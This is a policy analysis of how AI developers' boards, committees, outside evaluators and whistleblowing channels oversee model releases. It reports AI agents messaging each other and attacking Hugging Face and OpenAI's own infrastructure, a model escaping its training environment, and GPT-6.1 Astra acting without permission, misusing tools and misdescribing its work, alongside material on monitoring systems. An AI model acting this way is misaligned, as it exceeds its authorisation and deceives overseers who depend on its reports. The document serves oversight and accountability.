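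These objections apply most strongly to audits of the models. It takes far less expertise to find out whether a committee met before a release, whether it saw the full results and whether anyone overrode it. This may also be the most useful information for part-time directors, because they can act on a skipped procedure without settling a technical dispute.

The law requires only part of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose the assessor. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not. A newly listed company may set one up anyway to check its accounts, but never have it examine a safety test.

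### Models used inside the company

Release reviews give overseers a regular occasion to ask about a model, but a model used only inside the company may never go through one. Stix and colleagues therefore propose two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Between them, they would supervise decisions to use advanced models internally, through technical monitoring and human review, and enforce the rules on who may use a model and under what conditions. The company would also write up each system's abilities, tests and safeguards before using it, and share the document with selected staff and government agencies.

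The proposal would make someone explicitly responsible for internal use. It would not remove the information problem, because the board would probably get most of its information from the team, whose members would be company employees. The board would need the same protections on appointment and removal as any other overseer. It would also have to rely on general rules and alarms, because it could not review each use separately. On July 8, 2026, for example, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents for a single set of security experiments.

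### METR's six days at OpenAI

About 1,200 of those agents found a way to message one another, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. Two were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models. The third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They described the terms of their visit in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

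OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, from the evening of July 29. It asked them back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about how it had assembled the material, and again on August 15 and 16, when it provided a fuller set of data. They received more than a thousand extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and an archive of over 70,000 messages and files. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which Wijk found "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under investigation.

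Cotra said that the team's view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and that the team didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A report based on the two days OpenAI first offered would have missed this. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit, but the decision was OpenAI's to make.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It limited the work to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from the last week of that period. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, earlier incidents in training, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the break-in was probably more important for judging the incident's severity, according to The Indian Express. METR itself had asked for more the day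 before the visit began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wanted independent researchers to be able to trace such behaviour back to a model's training.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general terms of the visit. METR's private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

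METR's staff acknowledged in a footnote to the report that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators next time. They said this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Assessors who need an invitation have a reason to be tactful even when no company asks them to be. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had supported publication and called the collaboration an important precedent.

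In a second, overlapping exercise from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This time the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

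### The September pledges

Short visits like these are typical of outside evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their conclusions less certain. On September 12, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company temporarily, under an agreement on what they could see and publish. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the evaluators could speak directly to employees, follow decisions as managers made them and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments.

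Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, though it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids this conflict of interest by relying on donations, and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

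Publication was harder to agree on. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

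METR's team has six members, with company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

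In an earlier arrangement, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October to check part of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR published this on November 5, in the month of Anthropic's share offering, so the company did not suppress an awkward finding even then. But redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could help others develop AI faster.

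### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on November 16. Thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, approved of all four choices:

- Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and will set its own priorities within that run.
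- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted, so its work is closer to technical help than oversight. The table compares the other agreements with METR's summer visit and its arrangement at Anthropic.

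| Assessor | Access | Contact with staff | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July to August | Six days on site with transcripts and messages, on questions OpenAI set | Staff answered questions | Any non-public information beyond the general terms | Public report, with a statement on whether redactions mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Much as between colleagues | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | No company veto |
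| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Model versions and records from one training run | None listed | Confidential information | Findings after redaction |
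| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential information | Nothing on models used only internally |

Under Apollo's terms, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who approaches them but is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious complaint about a manager may well not be on the list, and would have to give up confidentiality to be heard. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

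Critics said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October also saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

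OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the list and request official statements about things they hear informally. One of its managers described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. Companies also have reason to be cautious about outsiders. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

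The lack of a standard explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of the pledge, since Altman had named the standard himself and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. A cautious start may still be sensible, and Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 is due to cover how test results influence release decisions. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. An internal audit unit would normally start with that question.

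### Who receives the findings

Embedded assessors could solve the board's information problem only if their findings reached the board. METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack went to OpenAI, and so did the 61-page report on monitoring. The terms published since then cover what the company receives and what the public may read, but they do not promise a copy to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or to Anthropic's trustees. An overseer who reads only the public version sees a redacted report. Executives may well pass the reports on, but then management again decides what the overseers see and when.

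Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks. American bank examiners address their reports to the bank's board, and directors commonly sign a page to confirm that they have read them. AI developers could do the same by having assessors send the full report to directors and management at the same time. The companies say they redact reports to keep secrets from competitors and criminals, which is not a reason to redact the copy sent to their own directors. Anthropic's trustees sit outside the company, so they might first have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

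## What the overseers can decide

An overseer with a secure seat and good information may still be unable to stop anything. The powers that an overseer can hold over a decision run from weak to strong:

- to be informed: management has to tell the overseer about the decision
- to advise: the overseer gives an opinion, which management may ignore
- to require a written answer: management may reject the opinion but has to give its reasons
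- to delay: the decision waits until management has dealt with the overseer's concerns
- to veto: the overseer can forbid the decision
- to dismiss: the overseer can remove the person who made it

A right to a written answer gives overseers some influence even when they can only make recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot make rules for airlines. But when it sends the secretary of transportation a recommendation, the secretary has to reply in writing within 90 days. If there is another crash, people can look up who refused a recommendation and the reason they gave.

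A power to delay can amount to a veto if the overseer alone decides when management has done enough to end the delay. Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power but a clumsy one, because directors who object to one release may not want to lose the executive over it.

It also matters whether a release needs the overseer's approval or goes ahead unless the overseer objects. If it needs approval, a doubtful overseer can hold it up by doing nothing. Part-time directors are more likely to miss something when a release goes ahead by default.

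### Where the existing bodies stand

The table gives each body's strongest formal power over a release, or over the people who decide on it.

| Body | Strongest formal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | The chief executive can decide without it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay or halt a release | A release does not need its approval |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Reverse a decision, replace the Group's directors | Most of its members are also Group directors |
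| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Withhold approval, under the 2025 rules | Is part of management |
| Anthropic's board | Reverse a decision, dismiss the chief executive | The founders' votes decide three of seven seats |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace three directors freely | Has no vote on releases |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | Approve plans for dangerous models | Are part of management |

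OpenAI has described the Safety and Security Committee's power in different ways. In September 2024, according to The Decoder, the committee could delay a release together with the full board. The following February, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee itself had this authority. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the committee review decisions but leaves reversing them to the board. Delaware's conditions for the October 2025 restructuring give the committee the most power, letting it require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. Whether the committee or the board holds this power matters because Altman sits on the Foundation's board but not on the committee.

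Google DeepMind's councils have more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 rules, the councils review and approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability, so in principle they can reject that response. But more senior executives could presumably overrule them.

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to the change log for the company's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can also approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. This comes close to a right to a written answer, except that the answer would come from an outside reviewer rather than management.

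### A release at OpenAI

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest danger level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out how a model gets from testing to release:

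1. Staff run automated tests and send the Safety Advisory Group a report on the model's abilities. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and can ask for deeper study first.
2. Staff write a second report, on safeguards. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each and the risk that remains.
3. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
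4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the decision.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive can accept a risk that the advisory group considers too high. He can also decide before the group has finished, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The procedure doesn't require him to explain in writing why he rejected a recommendation. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which discourages it from asking for a long delay when a small fix might be enough.

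The only real decision the group makes is whether the rules cover a model when that is unclear. This can matter a great deal for an AI agent that only OpenAI's own staff will use, because the rules cover such an agent only if it is a substantial advance on earlier systems.

The committee and the board become involved only at the end, and only if they choose to act. In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have a separate duty to oversee the risks. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which gives them this role, refers readers to the same procedure for how OpenAI makes release decisions.

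OpenAI had no Critical models when it wrote these rules and expected to update them before it had any. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was preparing a new version and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it went to customers. These reviews close part of the gap around internal models, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states only that its judgments "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

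### A release at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, under an older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, staff tested a new model against the policy's danger thresholds and sent a report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, took over that post in October 2024. The chief executive and the officer decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it, and only had to inform the board and the trust.

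Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But the company conceded that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Because test results did not settle the question, it mattered more who made the judgment, and the rules left that to two members of management. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

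The officer's duties included approving decisions on training and release, so a refusal could have worked as a veto. The policy did not cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The board could have overruled both, because a company's directors have authority over its management. The trustees could have forced a change only through the directors they elect.

Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers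 stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

The rewrite makes an overseer's job harder. A director who could once point to a broken promise may now have to argue that a model's risks outweigh its benefits to the world, and management will usually know more about that question. However, Anthropic describes its new governance commitments as similar to the old ones, and the trust's role in outside reviews was added after the rewrite.

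OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. OpenAI has to announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully.

### What twelve companies have promised

In a wider comparison published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and openness.

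Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75 percent on having an executive risk officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 percent each for mentioning a related role. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development, wording that an overseer can hardly enforce. They found that it is not clear who has the final decision or a veto.

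The typical company trailed the best practice found anywhere in the group by 55 percentage points on governance, but by only 22 on risk analysis. One proposed explanation is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for low scores on governance than on risk analysis.

The scores rate only published text and measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, so a company could score well for a committee that seldom meets. They also involve some subjective judgment, and Anthropic's scores predate its 2026 rewrite.

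METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the elements these policies share. Such conditions have an effect only if someone applies them, and two decisions in autumn 2026 give some idea of who does.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had scrapped the launch. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

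Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to exceed what the user allowed.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and names no oversight body. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the decision was up to Altman or someone he had designated. Most likely, then, the safety staff found the problems and management accepted their judgment. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended the cancellation, and the Safety and Security Committee may have pressed for it, but the company credits neither in its public statements.

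In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit for what he called a "seemingly unilateral" decision. But he objected that a private company should not be the one to decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

On September 20, a different OpenAI model escaped its isolated training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The training run ended about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1.

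No board committee could have met in time to stop that run. In an emergency, directors depend on rules they approved beforehand, which should cover who may stop a run and who may restart it. Directors are better able to oversee the restart, because it can wait until they meet.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

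Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose almost 16 percent that day. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed.

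*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage of the announcement, which begins "We recently decided" and mentions neither the board nor the trust. A newly listed company would normally tell its directors about a delay of this size, so they probably knew about it and may have approved it. But the public evidence suggests that management made the decision, which the chief executive announced in his own essay.

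### Chosen pauses and imposed pauses

A pause that management chooses has some advantages over one that an overseer imposes. The people who know the model best can act at once, and they can put resources behind the decision. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety work. A committee that can only delay a release cannot reassign staff.

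A voluntary pause is weak because the people who began it can end it. Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress, and OpenAI decided when its own training was safe to resume. If a competitor pulls ahead in the meantime, executives can relax the conditions they set.

Managers also pause only when they think it is worth the drawbacks. An overseer's power matters when management wants to go ahead and the overseer does not. There is no public sign of such a disagreement over GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's training run. The best-known case of an overseer acting against management is still Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, which did not concern a particular release.

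### Why a veto might never become public

The simplest explanation for the lack of public vetoes is that overseers are weak. They may have too little information to object, or may expect to lose if they do.

A strong overseer might hardly ever need a formal veto. A manager who expects the committee to refuse may fix the model before presenting it, or never present it at all. A committee chair can also get a launch moved by a month with a phone call. From outside, this kind of influence would look the same as having none.

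Overseers may also have blocked releases without disclosing it. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Secrecy may help directors speak freely, and publishing a veto could reveal to competitors or attackers what an unreleased model can do.

OpenAI's employees can learn a little more than the public because they may request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who compared the recommendation with the eventual release could see whether management had followed it. The company could tell the public each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed, and how many recommendations the chief executive rejected. These figures would reveal no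 technical secrets. Years of zeros could be interpreted in more than one way, but a single delay against management's wishes would show that the committee had real power to delay releases.

### Safety teams that management can redraw

Overseers rely on safety teams for their evidence, and management can reorganise those teams whenever it likes. OpenAI has done so repeatedly. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covers the changes up to April 2025:

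- May 2024: OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI that is smarter than humans safe. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power the company had promised it.
- July 2024: OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him.
- October 2024: OpenAI disbanded the team that advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence and moved its members to other departments.
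- Spring 2025: Candela left the post for a project on healthcare. A spokesperson said the preparedness work was now spread over several teams, with all governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

Preparedness is the most telling case because OpenAI's own rules had given the team a central job. The 2023 version of the framework required the team to run the research, tests and forecasts and combine them in regular reports to the advisory group. The team lost two heads in less than a year, and OpenAI announced neither change publicly when it happened. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

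OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company disbanded the team in July 2026, largely because they differ on what counts as a team. Constantin reported that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the leaders for each subject all report to Jain. The *Frontier Governance Framework* still listed a Head of Preparedness alongside the Head of Safety Systems in May, but the spokesperson's description in August did not mention a Head of Preparedness.

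Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together. The advisory group can still receive a report on each kind of risk, but unless Jain's office combines them, a danger that spans two subjects could go unnoticed. An AI agent that uses its hacking skills to escape from a training environment, for example, concerns both the cybersecurity specialists and those who study loss of control.

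OpenAI could have reorganised for innocent reasons. It has grown quickly, and specialists who work alongside the people building a model may notice a problem earlier than a separate team would. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the July changes, so safety staff could still get a launch stopped when management agreed with them.

The Safety Advisory Group still exists after these changes, at least in name. But OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one year at a time, choose its chair and can change its rules, so they could reorganize it as easily as they reorganized the teams. The Safety and Security Committee is harder to remove because OpenAI's management cannot cancel Delaware's conditions on its own.

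## Channels for raising concerns and contesting decisions

An employee's objection to a release may reach a board committee that could halt the release, depending on the company's channels and the type of objection.

An employee who thinks a new model isn't ready can tell her manager, which is ordinary disagreement. If her team skipped a test that the company's rules require, she can report a breach. If the team followed every rule and she still thinks the release is a mistake, she can contest a lawful decision. She can also refuse a task, such as signing off on the model. She can become an external whistleblower by taking her information to an authority with the power to act, such as a regulator. Or she can leak confidential documents to a journalist or anyone else who has no right to them.

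Reporting a breach, disputing a lawful decision, refusing a task, going to a regulator and leaking call for different responses, though people often confuse them. An investigator can settle a report of a breach by comparing what happened with the rule. A dispute over a lawful decision requires judgment because no rule settles it. Refusing a task may only mean that a colleague does it instead. A regulator may be able to force the company to change course, whereas a leak can only embarrass it, and the leaker usually breaks a confidentiality agreement.

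*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways of responding to an organisation in decline. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit can weaken voice. When Nigeria's railways deteriorated, the customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people who would have complained hardest. An AI developer can lose its most safety-minded researchers in the same way. But the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, because managers listen more closely to a researcher they are afraid of losing.

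Most people who raise concerns do so inside their organisation first. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all of them had raised their concerns informally and then tried an official channel before approaching the media. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites a similar pattern in finance. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first gone to their employer. A company with a bad internal channel may therefore learn from the press about a problem its own staff could have reported.

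### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2026) sets out its channels in a Raising Concerns Policy dated January 12, 2026. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides their concerns into two kinds. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, and includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of OpenAI's rules on AI safety. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards against misuse and new risks from a model's growing abilities.

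OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department, security investigators or the Compliance team. They can also report it anonymously through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and judges whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances. OpenAI may also notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations.

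Safety concerns follow a looser procedure. OpenAI prefers staff to settle them during normal work, because judging them requires a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Compliance consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It does not decide whether the employee is right. If the right people are deciding with enough information, Compliance can conclude that the company has made a proper business or policy decision. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets deadlines only for misconduct reports. Compliance tells the employee once the review is over.

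A breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could fall under either the procedure for safety concerns or the one for misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern but treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who wants a formal investigation therefore has a reason to accuse a colleague of breaking the rules on purpose, an accusation that is harder to prove than noncompliance and more likely to start a feud.

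OpenAI states that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can exchange messages with the reporter through the service. A specialist has less protection if the report describes a test that only three people ran, because its contents narrow down who could have written it.

Staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first, but they are not allowed to go to the press because OpenAI treats media leaks as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

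The previous version, from October 2024, was three pages long (OpenAI, 2024). It referred complaints about launches and research plans to the team responsible for the subject, so an objection to a launch could go straight back to the people launching the product. Compliance now looks at such an objection first and can send it to the board's safety committee. The 2026 version also introduced the deadlines for misconduct reports and gave Compliance the central role. AIWI had criticised the legal department's control of the old system, because a company's lawyers have a duty to the company rather than to the employee who complains.

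### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's reporting policy, published in December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time. Anthropic wrote it for employees and directors, though AIWI thought that outside research partners could probably use it too. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a compliance company. According to AIWI, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about him went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

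The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also commits the company to giving staff more than one person to whom they can bring concerns, including an executive who does not report to Kaplan. The company will investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and record its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, and prompt notice if a confirmed breach involves a serious safety risk. OpenAI's policy has no comparable promise of regular reports to the board.

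The choice of recipient matters because Kaplan also approves training and release decisions. If Kaplan were the only recipient, an employee who thought a release had broken the rules would have to complain to one of the people who approved it. If a report concerns Kaplan's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Amodei meets this condition because she sits on the board, but she is also a senior executive and co-founded the company with Kaplan.

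Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy also narrowed what staff can report, because some measures are now only recommendations for the whole industry, which the company cannot breach. An employee can still report that a risk report is missing or that a review was skipped, but it is harder to report that a model is too dangerous to release.

Employees can also express that opinion when Anthropic asks them to criticize its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the full final report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted one. The chief executive and Kaplan must then send the staff's feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can therefore get a dissenting view to both bodies without accusing a colleague of wrongdoing. But the two bodies normally receive it after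 the two executives have approved the report, and Anthropic does not promise to answer the employee who wrote it.

### What other developers publish

In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 other signatories, including former AI company employees and academics, called on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of demands. A company reaches the first by publishing its full policy, and the second by publishing results, such as how many reports it received, how many were anonymous and how many reporters complained of retaliation. The ratings measure openness rather than quality, so a company could score well by publishing a bad policy.

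In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only major developers with a published whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Google told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, that its public code of conduct counts as a whistleblowing policy, but the institute disagreed. The institute also found that Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access, and it found no public policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

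No AI developer had reached the second level when AIWI began its campaign, although a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company.

Statistics would be useful because a company can receive few reports either when little is wrong or when nobody trusts the channel. AIWI cites a 2020 study at George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This correlation does not prove that reporting prevented them, since well-run companies may encourage both good conduct and reporting.

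### How well the channels work

In 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy, the Future of Life Institute sent companies a questionnaire. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered the questions on whistleblowing. All four said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. They differed on what staff can report. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected every kind of concern on the list, including credible safety worries that involve no breach of policy. OpenAI selected everything except misleading statements to outsiders about a model's abilities, and xAI selected only violations of the law.

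The companies supplied these answers themselves, and at least one seems to overstate the protection its policy gives. The institute asked whether the policy protects staff who turn to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI selected the answer with the broadest protection, but its explanation mentioned only government agencies.

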